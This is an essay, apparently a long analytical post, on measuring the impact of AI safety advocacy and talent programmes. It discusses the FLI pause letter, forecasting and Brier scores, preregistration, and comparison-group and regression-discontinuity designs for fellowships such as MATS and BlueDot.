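Suppose that on the day before the release, FLI had written down the probability that a leading AI company would announce a pause by the end of September. A figure of 3 per cent would support Tegmark's later account that he hadn't expected a pause, while 40 per cent would make that account look wrong. His word in September is weaker evidence than a written forecast, because people often remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were.

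FLI had a good reason not to publish such a number. A demand carries less weight if the people making it announce that it has a 3 per cent chance of success. But FLI could have dated a forecast without making it public by leaving a sealed copy with a lawyer or a funder. It could also have published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast's text. If the text includes some random characters, nobody can work it out from the code. Once FLI released the text, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that FLI had not changed the text.

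Forecasting sites show how to phrase a question of this kind. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* resolves as yes if at least one of the three announces, before 2026, that it is pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, however long the pause. People could still argue about what counts as "a certain size", but much less than they could about whether companies had "slowed down".

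Another forecasting site, Metaculus, asked its users whether the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Google and Meta would sign FLI's letter by the end of May 2023. None did. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause the week the letter came out. FLI could easily have found help with forecasting, since Metaculus's chief executive signed the letter and Metaculus later worked with FLI on a two-day workshop in which forecasters and subject experts assessed policies for reducing AI risk.

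The more diffuse goal could have had forecasts too. FLI might have sealed these three, with numbers invented here:

| Forecast dated 21 March 2023 | Chance | What the forecast would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause in large training runs by 30 September | 3% | Whether FLI expected a pause |
| Senators discuss slowing AI development at a committee hearing by 30 September | 40% | Whether FLI was counting on politicians to respond |
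| The share of AI researchers who would feel safe arguing publicly for a slowdown rises by ten percentage points by 30 September | 50% | Whether people became less afraid to speak |

The forecast about researchers is the closest to Tegmark's key goal, and it could have turned out to be wrong. To check it, FLI would have needed to survey researchers before the release. Such a survey is inexpensive, but it can't be done afterwards.

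A rough forecast about the letter is on record, and it was specific enough to be proved wrong. The commenter who had watched the letter's preparation thought it was heading for 100,000 signatures. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the number at more than 30,000. FLI had to remove fake names, which may explain part of the gap.

### ChatGPT as a rival cause

A forecast could show what FLI was aiming for, but not whether the letter caused it. Tegmark credited the letter with prompting Senate hearings, making politicians comfortable asking about AI, and changing the polls. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than four months before the letter and GPT-4 earlier the same month. Both gave people plenty of reasons to talk about AI.

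Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Their abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but their monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the real increase may have been smaller.

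Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Because coverage also grew, the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent.

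FLI's letter came out about 16 weeks into the 26-week later period. Ryazanov and colleagues compared each half of the year as a whole, so their comparison cannot separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's. They did not set out to separate the two effects, and they say their method cannot establish causes.

Much of the new worry concerned fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, and ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than an open letter about giant AI experiments. Vague or very broad threats from AI also became about twice as common among the danger-related sentences, and the letter may have contributed to that. But the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 per cent. If the letter had turned journalists' attention to such systems, that share should have risen. This is only weak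 evidence against the letter's influence, because most of the later period came before the letter and the signatories mostly used other words for the systems they feared.

A researcher could test much better whether the FLI letter changed public debate by counting the articles each week that mention pausing or slowing down AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave journalists many reasons to write about AI, but no particular reason to write about a six-month pause. A jump in the week of the letter would show that it reached the newspapers. If the count was back to its old level by June, the letter was a brief news story. If the count was still high in the autumn, in articles that no longer mentioned the letter, the claim that FLI had changed the debate would be much stronger.

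*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a more recent study, finds that the question of speed has become central to how people discuss AI. Anthis and colleagues used software to find topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three main debates: how people create AI, whether it is more like a tool or a mind, and how people should use it, especially whether to speed it up or slow it down. This is consistent with Tegmark's claim, but ChatGPT alone could also have made people ask how fast AI should go. The study aimed to build a theory from the data, and its two rounds of interviews took place before and after both events, so the interviews can't separate the events' effects.

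Polls have the same weakness. Tegmark cited a September 2023 poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but it cannot show a change in opinion unless someone had asked the same question before the letter. Pollsters' decision to ask about a pause may be better evidence of the letter's influence than the answers they got.

In his review a year later, Aguirre is more restrained than Tegmark was in his interview. He acknowledges that the companies did not pause and if anything sped up. He also lists President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit and the EU's AI Act, but doesn't say that the letter caused them. That caution is sensible, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the letter. The letter might have affected a particular clause, and anyone who thinks so could look for evidence in the drafts.

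Claims that the letter did harm need the same scrutiny. Reid Hoffman, who had a commercial interest as co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers. He offered no more evidence than Tegmark did. A survey could have tested his claim by asking developers whether the letter made them trust its organisers less. In July 2026, according to Democracy Now!, more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. That is weak evidence against the idea that the 2023 letter had made such demands disreputable among developers.

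The 2026 letter may be a delayed result of the 2023 one, but this is hard to establish. More than three years of faster AI development separate the two, and supporters of the 2023 letter could have made the same claim about almost any later call for caution. A supporter who had predicted in 2023 that, by the end of 2026, senior employees of the leading companies would publicly ask for a way to slow down would have much better evidence.

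### An experiment on distraction

Some critics of the letter accused its signatories of hype. Others thought that talk of AI destroying humanity distracted from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The Future of Life Institute replied that people could care about both. The dispute is about an effect spread across millions of readers, and it might have gone on indefinitely.

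In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI causes now. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and then measured how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout.

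Participants were randomly assigned headlines, so ChatGPT's launch and other events affected every group alike. If worry about present harms had fallen among people who read about catastrophe, the critics would have had good evidence that such headlines distract individual readers. It did not fall, which counts against their claim.

The experiments have less bearing on newspapers, legislatures and donors. A reader can worry about two things at once, but front pages have limited space, committees have limited time and donors have limited money. A critic who believes that talk of catastrophe takes up these limited resources could test this by comparing what committees discussed, or which grants funders turned down, before and after such talk increased. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, while the public debate has gone on for years.

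FLI could have run a similar experiment by showing the letter to a random half of a group of AI researchers and an ordinary article about GPT-4 to the rest, then asking everyone whether they would feel safe telling colleagues that AI should slow down. It would have needed about 1,600 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and could have recruited that many more easily from the general public. The experiment would show whether reading the letter makes people less afraid to speak. It would not measure the effect of knowing that thousands of others had signed, unless FLI told some readers how many had.

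### Views per dollar

People who run outreach campaigns seldom do such experiments, and some judge their work by views per dollar. This measure is quick to calculate and can reveal expensive videos that few people watch. But a view does not show that the viewer learned anything, remembered it or acted on it. The adjusted scores that Abramovitch and Chen gave AI safety videos only partly correct for this.

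Suppose two campaigns each cost $20,000. One gets a million views and changes the mind of one viewer in 1,000. The other gets 100,000 views and changes the minds of three in 100:

| | Popular campaign | Persuasive campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Views per dollar | 50 | 5 |
| People persuaded | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost per person persuaded | $20 | $6.67 |

The popular campaign gets ten times as many views per dollar but persuades a third as many people. The funder can only find this out by measuring persuasion, for example by showing the video to a random half of a survey panel and asking both halves about AI a month later. If about half the panel would agree with the message anyway, detecting an effect of three percentage points takes roughly 4,400 people in each half. Detecting the popular campaign's effect, a tenth of a point, would take about four million in each half, so no realistic survey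 could distinguish it from zero. The campaign might still be worthwhile, but its organisers should not report views as the number of people persuaded.

A campaign may also aim to make people act, in which case its organisers should say beforehand which action they will count and how many people they expect to take it. The makers of the Siliconversations video, which led to more than 2,000 emails, could have forecast 1,000, for example. Anyone hoping to start career changes with a video would need to choose a different measure, such as applications to training programmes over the following two years, and record that choice before seeing how many emails came in. Otherwise, if there were few emails, they could always claim afterwards that the video was meant to influence careers.

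### How accurate one funder's forecasts were

Few organisations in AI safety have published a record of their own forecasts. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did so in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022). Staff who recommended a grant could attach predictions to it, each with a probability and a date. By 16 March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false.

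The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. The forecaster takes the probability given to each event, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The average of these squares is the Brier score, so lower is better. Imagine that a grant officer makes three predictions about a policy group:

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
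| It hires a researcher by June | 0.80 | Yes | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| It publishes a report by September | 0.60 | No | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| A minister cites the report by December | 0.30 | No | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The officer's Brier score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.16. Someone who gave every event a probability of 0.50 would score 0.25 whatever happened. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who was certain and wrong every time would score 1.

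Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, somewhat better than 0.25. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, scored about 0.21, although they answered different questions.

A Brier score combines two abilities. Calibration means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Resolution means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to those that do not. About half of Open Philanthropy's scored predictions came true, so a grant officer who always wrote "50 per cent" would have been almost perfectly calibrated and of no use in choosing between grants. Prieto gives the resolution as 0.037 on a scale where the best possible value was 0.25. Since the Brier score equals the calibration error plus the uncertainty of the events minus the resolution, the calibration error must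 have been tiny:

0.217 ≈ 0.004 + 0.250 − 0.037

A funder would get the same resolution by sorting its predictions into two equal groups, with 69 per cent coming true in one and 31 per cent in the other. That is useful information about a grant, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one project. Staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast, and Prieto was unsure whether spending more time would be worthwhile.

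The staff did worst on the predictions they were most confident about. Events to which they gave more than a 90 per cent chance happened slightly more than half the time, but only eight such predictions had been scored. If eight independent events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, five or fewer will happen about 4 per cent of the time. The staff were therefore probably overconfident, though eight predictions are too few to show by how much.

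The overall record may also look better than it should, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it. That person knew the grant best but had a reason to be generous in doubtful cases. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal, and staff had marked 115 more as not assessed. If these 602 missing predictions had an average Brier score of 0.29, the average for all predictions that had come due would be 0.25, the same as guessing 50 per cent every time. The missing predictions' actual average is unknown and could be lower than the 0.217 for the scored predictions.

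Most of Open Philanthropy's published examples are easy to check, such as whether a group would hire staff within nine months or open offices in two more European countries. A funder can use such predictions to see whether a project is on schedule, but not whether it is having any influence. One prediction, that the group would play "a lead role" in winning more than 20 promises to stop using eggs from caged hens, involved both questions. The scorer can count the promises but has to judge whether the group took the lead. Another prediction gave an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, an outcome the forecasters could help bring about.

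The most useful example for diffuse work is a forecast that gave a 75 per cent chance that an expert the staff trusted would think a group's work "very good" after two years. Such a forecast can be checked by asking the expert, even though influence on a field may leave nothing to count. A funder could make the test harder to fudge by naming the expert in the record and having a colleague ask the question without revealing the forecast. The colleague could also ask about several other groups, so that the expert would not know which answer mattered. For a claim about public debate, the funder could name five people who follow the subject, including two who dislike the project, and let a majority decide whether the debate had changed as predicted.

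Even then, as with the forecasts about California's law, a correct forecast does not show that the grant caused the outcome. A grant officer can address this by writing down the probability of the outcome with the grant and without it. If these are 60 and 55 per cent, the officer is claiming that the grant adds five percentage points. Only one estimate can be scored for any single project. But a funder that also forecasts outcomes for the applicants it rejects will eventually learn whether its estimates for unfunded projects are accurate, which most funders have no way of knowing.

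Almost half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13 per cent had horizons of four years or more. The longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, which is encouraging for work on norms, since that takes years. But staff chose their own questions and may have avoided distant events that seemed too hard to predict. The record also ends in 2022, and it covers a mix of causes, which makes it an uncertain guide to AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving still asks its staff to forecast, and a score for its AI safety predictions alone would be more useful to donors in the field than the old average.

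### What happened when scientists fixed their outcomes in advance

In science, this practice is called preregistration. Researchers record their main outcome and analysis plan before they see the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined its effect in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000, when researchers had to register such trials and declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8 per cent) did.

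Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found a similar gap in psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), they compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish after reviewing the study plan, before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

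Neither comparison was a randomised experiment. Heart treatments had improved by 2000, which left less room for new drugs to do better, and psychologists may choose registered reports to test ideas they doubt or to repeat other people's studies. Registered reports also keep journals from rejecting studies because of disappointing results, so preregistration may not explain the whole difference. But the gaps are so large that at least some of the earlier successes probably came from researchers choosing what to report after seeing the data.

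A grant report gives its authors the same freedom. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a project influenced public debate. If it did, its main outcome will improve with probability 0.80, and if it did not, the outcome will still improve by chance with probability 0.05. When the project names that outcome in advance and it improves, the donor's probability rises to

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

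Now suppose the project waits, looks at ten independent outcomes and reports whichever has improved. Even if it had no influence, the chance that at least one of the ten improves is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. If it did have influence, but only on its main outcome, the chance is about 0.87. An improvement now raises the donor's probability only to

(0.30 × 0.87) / (0.30 × 0.87 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.48

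The report may contain the same graph in both cases. In 2023 FLI could choose from hearings, polls, summits, laws and newspaper coverage. ChatGPT was increasing several of these, so the chance that at least one would improve without the letter was far higher than 0.40. Training programmes for newcomers to AI safety have a similar choice, because they rarely say in advance which outcome will count.

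Project teams can still report changes they did not foresee. Twelve of the 25 later heart trials found a benefit on some outcome other than the main one, and such findings can suggest what to study next. Teams can report an unexpected effect on public debate in the same way, by describing it, saying that nobody predicted it, and predicting what should follow if it is real.

Registering a prediction also does little good if the prediction is too easy. A project that gives a 95 per cent chance to each of ten near-certainties, such as publishing its annual report, will get a Brier score of 0.0025, close to a perfect 0, if all of them happen. A donor can guard against this by asking an outsider to forecast the same ten events. If the outsider scores equally well, the project's score shows only that the questions were easy. The donor could also choose some of the questions, particularly about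 effects on people who do not work for the project.

Vague wording lets a project decide what counts as success after the result is known. If a project predicts that AI safety will be "a mainstream issue" by 2028, its staff can find enough evidence that year to say the prediction came true. They could instead predict that at least three of the ten largest newspapers by circulation will publish an editorial in favour of compulsory safety tests. That captures only part of what they mean by mainstream, so they might add a few other signs and say how many must appear. If no set of signs seems adequate, a named panel can decide, as long as its members agree to serve before the project begins.

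Unscored forecasts mislead readers who assume that the scored ones are typical. A funder could publish the number of overdue forecasts beside every Brier score and have someone who did not work on the grant do the scoring. It could also count any forecast still unscored six months after its date as a miss, with the full penalty for the probability given. That rule would have been harsh on Open Philanthropy staff if some of their 487 overdue predictions were only waiting for a grant renewal, but it would also have given them a strong reason to ask their grantees sooner.

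## Comparison groups and claims about talent

A fellowship that correctly predicts 12 placements still has to show how many of those people would not have been placed without its help. AI safety programmes can readily find a comparison group among their rejected applicants, since they turn away most people who apply and keep records of them.

### What it takes to add one person

"Our programme grows the field" sounds like a claim about how many people work in it. The 2026 audit of talent programmes, by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, pointed out that a placement supports this claim only if the person would not have entered the field otherwise and the employer would not have filled the job with someone equally good.

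The earlier example of a fellowship with 12 placements and a counterfactual impact of 3 people covered only the first condition. Suppose two of those three people took jobs for which the employer had a runner-up who would have done just as well. Then the fellowship has added one person's work to the field. The two runners-up may take other safety jobs and displace other candidates in turn, but this adds someone only if the last job in the chain would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to a weaker candidate.

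None of the programmes in the audit has published anything about runners-up. The closest evidence the auditor found came from 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements involved an employer hiring someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Employers could settle many cases by saying, when they hire, who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the person they chose had not applied. The auditor also suggested looking at how long vacancies last and how often employers readvertise them.

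Whether a new hire fills a gap or displaces someone probably depends on the job. A review by Weronika Żurek, which the auditor cites, suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. If that is right, one more junior researcher is more likely to displace someone than to fill a gap. But people who run fellowships report that leading organisations compete fiercely for a small pool of qualified candidates. Both could be true if many people finish the programmes but employers want only a few of them.

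Programmes also claim benefits that don't require adding anyone to the field, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claimed benefit | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Participants enter the field sooner | Months from application to first safety job, for participants and for similar applicants who missed out |
| Employers spend less on recruitment | Hiring managers' estimates of what it would have cost to find the same person |
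| The programme reaches people who would never have considered AI safety | Career plans that applicants wrote down at the start, and what similar rejected applicants went on to do |
| Participants choose more useful jobs | The job each applicant was aiming for and the job they took, in both groups |
| Participants start new organisations | Founders' plans from before the programme, and any organisations that rejected applicants founded |

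A placement rate can't distinguish between these benefits. Unless a programme says in advance which one it is aiming for, it can respond to any disappointing result by claiming another.

### What 17 programmes publish

The audit covered 17 programmes, from online courses to full-time research fellowships. Its author used AI to search for evidence and then checked every figure against the programme's own page.

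| What the programme has done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published any comparison group | 0 |
| Chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Given the response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Given a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Stated caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discusses its counterfactual impact relies on participants' self-reports. Yet according to the auditor, all 17 programmes score their applicants, reject a large majority and keep applicants' contact details. Donors had already put at least $70 million into such programmes.

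Some of the most impressive placement figures are the hardest to check. LASR Labs, a research programme, states in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives a figure of 58 out of 83 in an appeal for donations. Neither has published an impact report. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, says that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

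The auditor thought the richest programmes tended to share the least data. Ryan Kidd of MATS, one of the largest research fellowships, objected that MATS has the most money of the group and shares a lot. He added that AI Safety Camp, which the auditor had praised for commissioning an outside assessment, did so because it was struggling to raise funds. Seventeen programmes and a few striking examples are too little evidence to show that money makes programmes careless. Kidd's explanation is also a criticism of donors, because it implies that programmes publish evidence when they are short of money and stop when they have enough.

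The audit covers only what programmes publish, and Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail without releasing the results. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, soon released an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder, and said the audit had helped prompt the release. The assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for alumni who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its outcomes before the alumni survey, though not before the cohorts ran. It has no comparison group yet, but says it will aim for one for its next cohort.

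### What participants say about themselves

A placement count can far exceed a programme's own estimate of its effect. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 participants were working on AI safety when the course began, and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by the time of the review. A before-and-after count would show an increase of 105 people, but BlueDot credited the course with 20, based on participants' survey answers and the career plans they had described when they applied.

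The course cost about £150,000 in total, or £440 for each of its 342 participants. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people, but £7,500 for each of the 20.

BlueDot says it helped the other 85 people find opportunities sooner. If it saved each of them six months, which is only a guess, the field gained 42.5 years of work. Twenty extra people would contribute 40 years of work in two years and 200 in ten. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within two years could value the faster start about as much as the new entrants, but one with a longer horizon should value the new entrants much more.

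Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, was too pessimistic when he wrote in 2024 that, because people sign up out of an existing interest, a programme can never know which steps they took because of the course. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, so it turned down about 108 people who were also interested. What they did next would help to show where interest leads without the course, although BlueDot would have to account for having preferred the other applicants.

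MATS pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, and it has published one of the more detailed alumni surveys. In 2024, it reported answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of the respondents, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment, either at an organisation or independently. About 85 alumni did not answer, so the share among all alumni of the four programmes could have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

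MATS also asked whether alumni would have published their research without the programme. It reported that 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, but did not separate the two answers. Only 68 per cent of alumni had published anything, so the 78 per cent is presumably a share of that group and amounts to about 38 people. If "possibly" means a 20 per cent chance and "probably" means 70 per cent, their answers could represent between 8 and 27 extra publications. A further 14 per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10 per cent said by more than six.

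The auditor thought the most significant finding might be that 30 per cent of alumni would have come without a stipend, and argued that people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. But people would also come unpaid if they expected the programme to transform their careers, so the figure barely helps a donor choose between the two explanations.

Kidd replied that MATS was working on an updated analysis. The closest thing published so far is a page on a 2025 alumni survey with 123 respondents. MATS warns that the sample leans towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound. The page also gives inconsistent figures for the share working at AI safety organisations. Its table implies about 95 per cent of the respondents it covers, while its commentary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also implies that 81 per cent work at leading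 AI companies, so the two categories must overlap heavily. The survey has no comparison group, so even consistent figures could not show how many of these people MATS had added.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which newcomers join small research teams. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, which published it in 2024. Arb surveyed former participants and looked at what they were doing now. It estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants had become AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The two ranges are consistent, since they imply that the camp spent around $1,200 to $1,500 on each participant.

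Arb doubted its own estimate, noting that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. Someone whose involvement rose sharply afterwards might have become as involved without it, and Arb had no comparison group to resolve this.

The organisers were also paying for the assessment, and they were appealing for donations when they cited its early results. A critic on LessWrong argued that evaluators are rarely willing to strongly criticise the people who pay them. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, accepted that readers should treat the assessment with some scepticism. He pointed out that the main evaluator had no connection with the camp, although a colleague had taken part in its early editions. The camp published the whole assessment, including the least flattering parts, which is more than any other programme in the audit had done.

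An assessment of past participants may also be out of date. A reviewer for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to AI safety projects, had been happy with grants to the early camps but advised against funding a later one, because most of its project leaders and their research plans seemed weaker. Even a careful comparison of the early participants with rejected applicants would not have shown whether the reviewer was right about the later camp.

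Two programmes can also claim credit for the same person's work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, attended both AI Safety Camp and MATS. He has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and an organiser of the camp has cited his publications as an example of what its alumni achieve. Apollo may have needed both programmes, in which case each could truthfully claim credit for it, but a donor who added up their claims would count Apollo twice.

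### Asking people who did not get in

Future Academy, a programme outside the audit, shows that surveying rejected applicants is cheap. It ran from October 2022 to April 2023 and introduced students and young professionals to effective altruism. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that the organisers sent a survey to their 30 best rejected applicants, offering a $20 gift card to anyone who answered, and that 14 responded.

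The organisers scored everyone on how much good they expected the person's career to do. A person on track for a useful career scored 10, and most others scored 0, 1 or 2. The fellows' total was 79. The organisers multiplied the rejected applicants' total by 1.5 to make up for the smaller group, got 46.5, and reported that this was about 40 per cent lower than the fellows' total.

The real gap was smaller, because the fellows' total covers 25 people, which matches the number who started before four dropped out, while the rejected applicants' total represents only 21. Per person, the fellows averaged 3.16 and the rejected applicants 2.21, which is 30 per cent lower. The gap is also very sensitive to individual scores. If one more of the 14 rejected applicants had scored 10 instead of 0, it would have fallen to about 7 per cent.

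The organisers also scored the two groups on different evidence. They knew the fellows well, but judged the rejected applicants from short survey answers and, in a few cases, LinkedIn profiles. When both groups judged themselves, 92 per cent of fellows and 71 per cent of rejected applicants said they had changed their careers for the better.

Impact Academy admits most of these weaknesses, including its own bias and the lack of random selection. Comparing participants with the best rejected applicants has a further problem that a larger survey would not fix. The organisers had reasons for rejecting those applicants, so the people they accepted may have been heading for better careers from the start.

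### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Regression discontinuity can separate the effect of a programme from the effect of choosing strong applicants. It works when a programme admits everyone who reaches a certain score and rejects the rest. If the cutoff is 70, applicants who scored 70 are usually much like those who scored 69, but only the first group got in. If the two groups' later careers differ sharply, the programme is the likely reason.

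Suppose several fellowships pool their records, with scores out of 100 and an admission line at 70. A researcher checks who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision and finds these invented results:

| Score | Admitted? | Working on AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | No | 20% |
| 60–64 | No | 24% |
| 65–69 | No | 28% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 44% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 48% |
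| 80–84 | Yes | 52% |

If each band has the same number of people, 48 per cent of those admitted work on AI safety, compared with 24 per cent of those rejected. Part of this 24-point gap comes from admitting stronger people, because the share working on AI safety rises with the score even among those rejected, by 0.8 percentage points for each point of score. A fellowship that used these figures to claim it doubles people's chances would therefore overstate its effect.

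To remove that part, the researcher extends the trend on each side to the admission line. The middle of the 65–69 band is 67 and the middle of the 70–74 band is 72, so at a score of 70 the two trends predict:

Without the fellowship: 28 + 0.8 × (70 − 67) = 30.4 per cent

With the fellowship: 44 − 0.8 × (72 − 70) = 42.4 per cent

The jump at the admission cutoff is 12 percentage points, half of the original gap. This is the estimated effect of admission on someone who only just got in.

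The researcher should then check whether the method's assumption holds. If staff raised favourites' scores to get them over the cutoff, unusually many applicants will have scored exactly 70 or 71. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should also be similar in ways the fellowship could not have affected, such as what they had published before they applied. If earlier publications also jump at the cutoff, the two groups already differed before the fellowship.

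Some rejected applicants will have joined another fellowship. The comparison then measures how much better this fellowship is than the alternatives, which is useful to a donor choosing between programmes but underestimates the total effect of fellowships. Rejection may also discourage people. In a 2018 study of early-career research grants in the Netherlands, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found that people who narrowly missed a grant won much less funding later, partly because they applied for less. If the same happens in AI safety, part of the 12-point jump comes from rejection discouraging applicants.

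The method also needs a cutoff that decides who gets in. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications, used scores to choose roughly 600 applicants for mentors to consider, made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. The most obvious cutoff, the score needed to be among the 600, is unsuitable because applicants just above it hardly ever got in. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* looks at the 14 lowest scorers who had passed that cutoff in the usual way on the main research track, and no mentor had put any of them on a ranked list. A researcher would therefore find no jump in outcomes at that cutoff, even if the fellowship were excellent.

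A better comparison would use each mentor's own list and match the last person accepted with the first person left waiting. These two people probably differ little, since MATS found that application information explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. The method only requires that people just above and just below the cut-off be similar, even if the cut-off isn't arbitrary. An ML4Good worker made a related objection to the audit, that some programmes have no arbitrary cut-off because they admit everyone who passes a fixed standard, but the same worker expected little difference between a programme's 15th and 16th candidates.

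### How many people a study needs

A single cohort is far too small for a comparison of applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. The audit puts MATS at 60 scholars, ARENA at 30 and LASR Labs at 12 to 16, and only a few in each will have been close to the cutoff. If 42 per cent of people just above it and 30 per cent of those just below it work in AI safety, a comparison of ten people from each group would estimate that 12-point difference with a margin of error of about 42 percentage points either way.

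Even a simple comparison needs about 250 people on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. If each cohort supplies ten people per side, that takes 25 cohorts, which 17 programmes running two cohorts a year would produce in about nine months. Estimating the sloping trends as well takes roughly three times as many people, or a little over two years of cohorts. Programmes have been running for longer than that, so many of the records already exist.

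One commenter worried that a study with too few people would find no clear effect, and that readers would conclude the programmes had failed. Such a result would mean little, for the same reason that missing evidence did in the think tank example. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 0.50 probability that a fellowship raises people's chances by 12 percentage points, and otherwise expects no effect. If a study with ten people in each group finds no clear difference, that probability falls only to about 0.49, whereas the same result with 250 in each group lowers it to 0.17. Researchers should work out how many people they need before they begin, and a programme that publishes a tiny study should not present it as a test it has passed.

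Pooling gives an average across many programmes, which may hide one that is excellent and another that is useless. Programmes also use different scoring systems, so a researcher would have to measure how far each applicant scored from their programme's admission cutoff. Applicants gave their information for admission decisions, not for research, so the auditor recommends either asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal basis for using their data, and adding a consent box to future application forms.

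The result would apply only to people near the admission cutoff. It would help a donor decide whether to fund 70 places instead of 60, but it would not show what the programme did for its best participants or whether it should exist.

### Urgency and mentors' time

Kidd's fullest reply was to a commenter who had suggested that MATS run one admissions round in which it chose among its best applicants at random. That would give better evidence than regression discontinuity, because chance alone would separate the groups. Kidd doubted that it would be worth the harm:

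- He expects AI to match human abilities across the board within a few years, so every cohort counts, and slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of the best mentors.
- MATS does not pay its mentors, who choose their own fellows. Kidd calls them the programme's main client, and thinks strong ones are much rarer than strong fellows. They might leave if MATS assigned people to them by lot.
- The most valuable results, such as new organisations, leading jobs and research that defines a field, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

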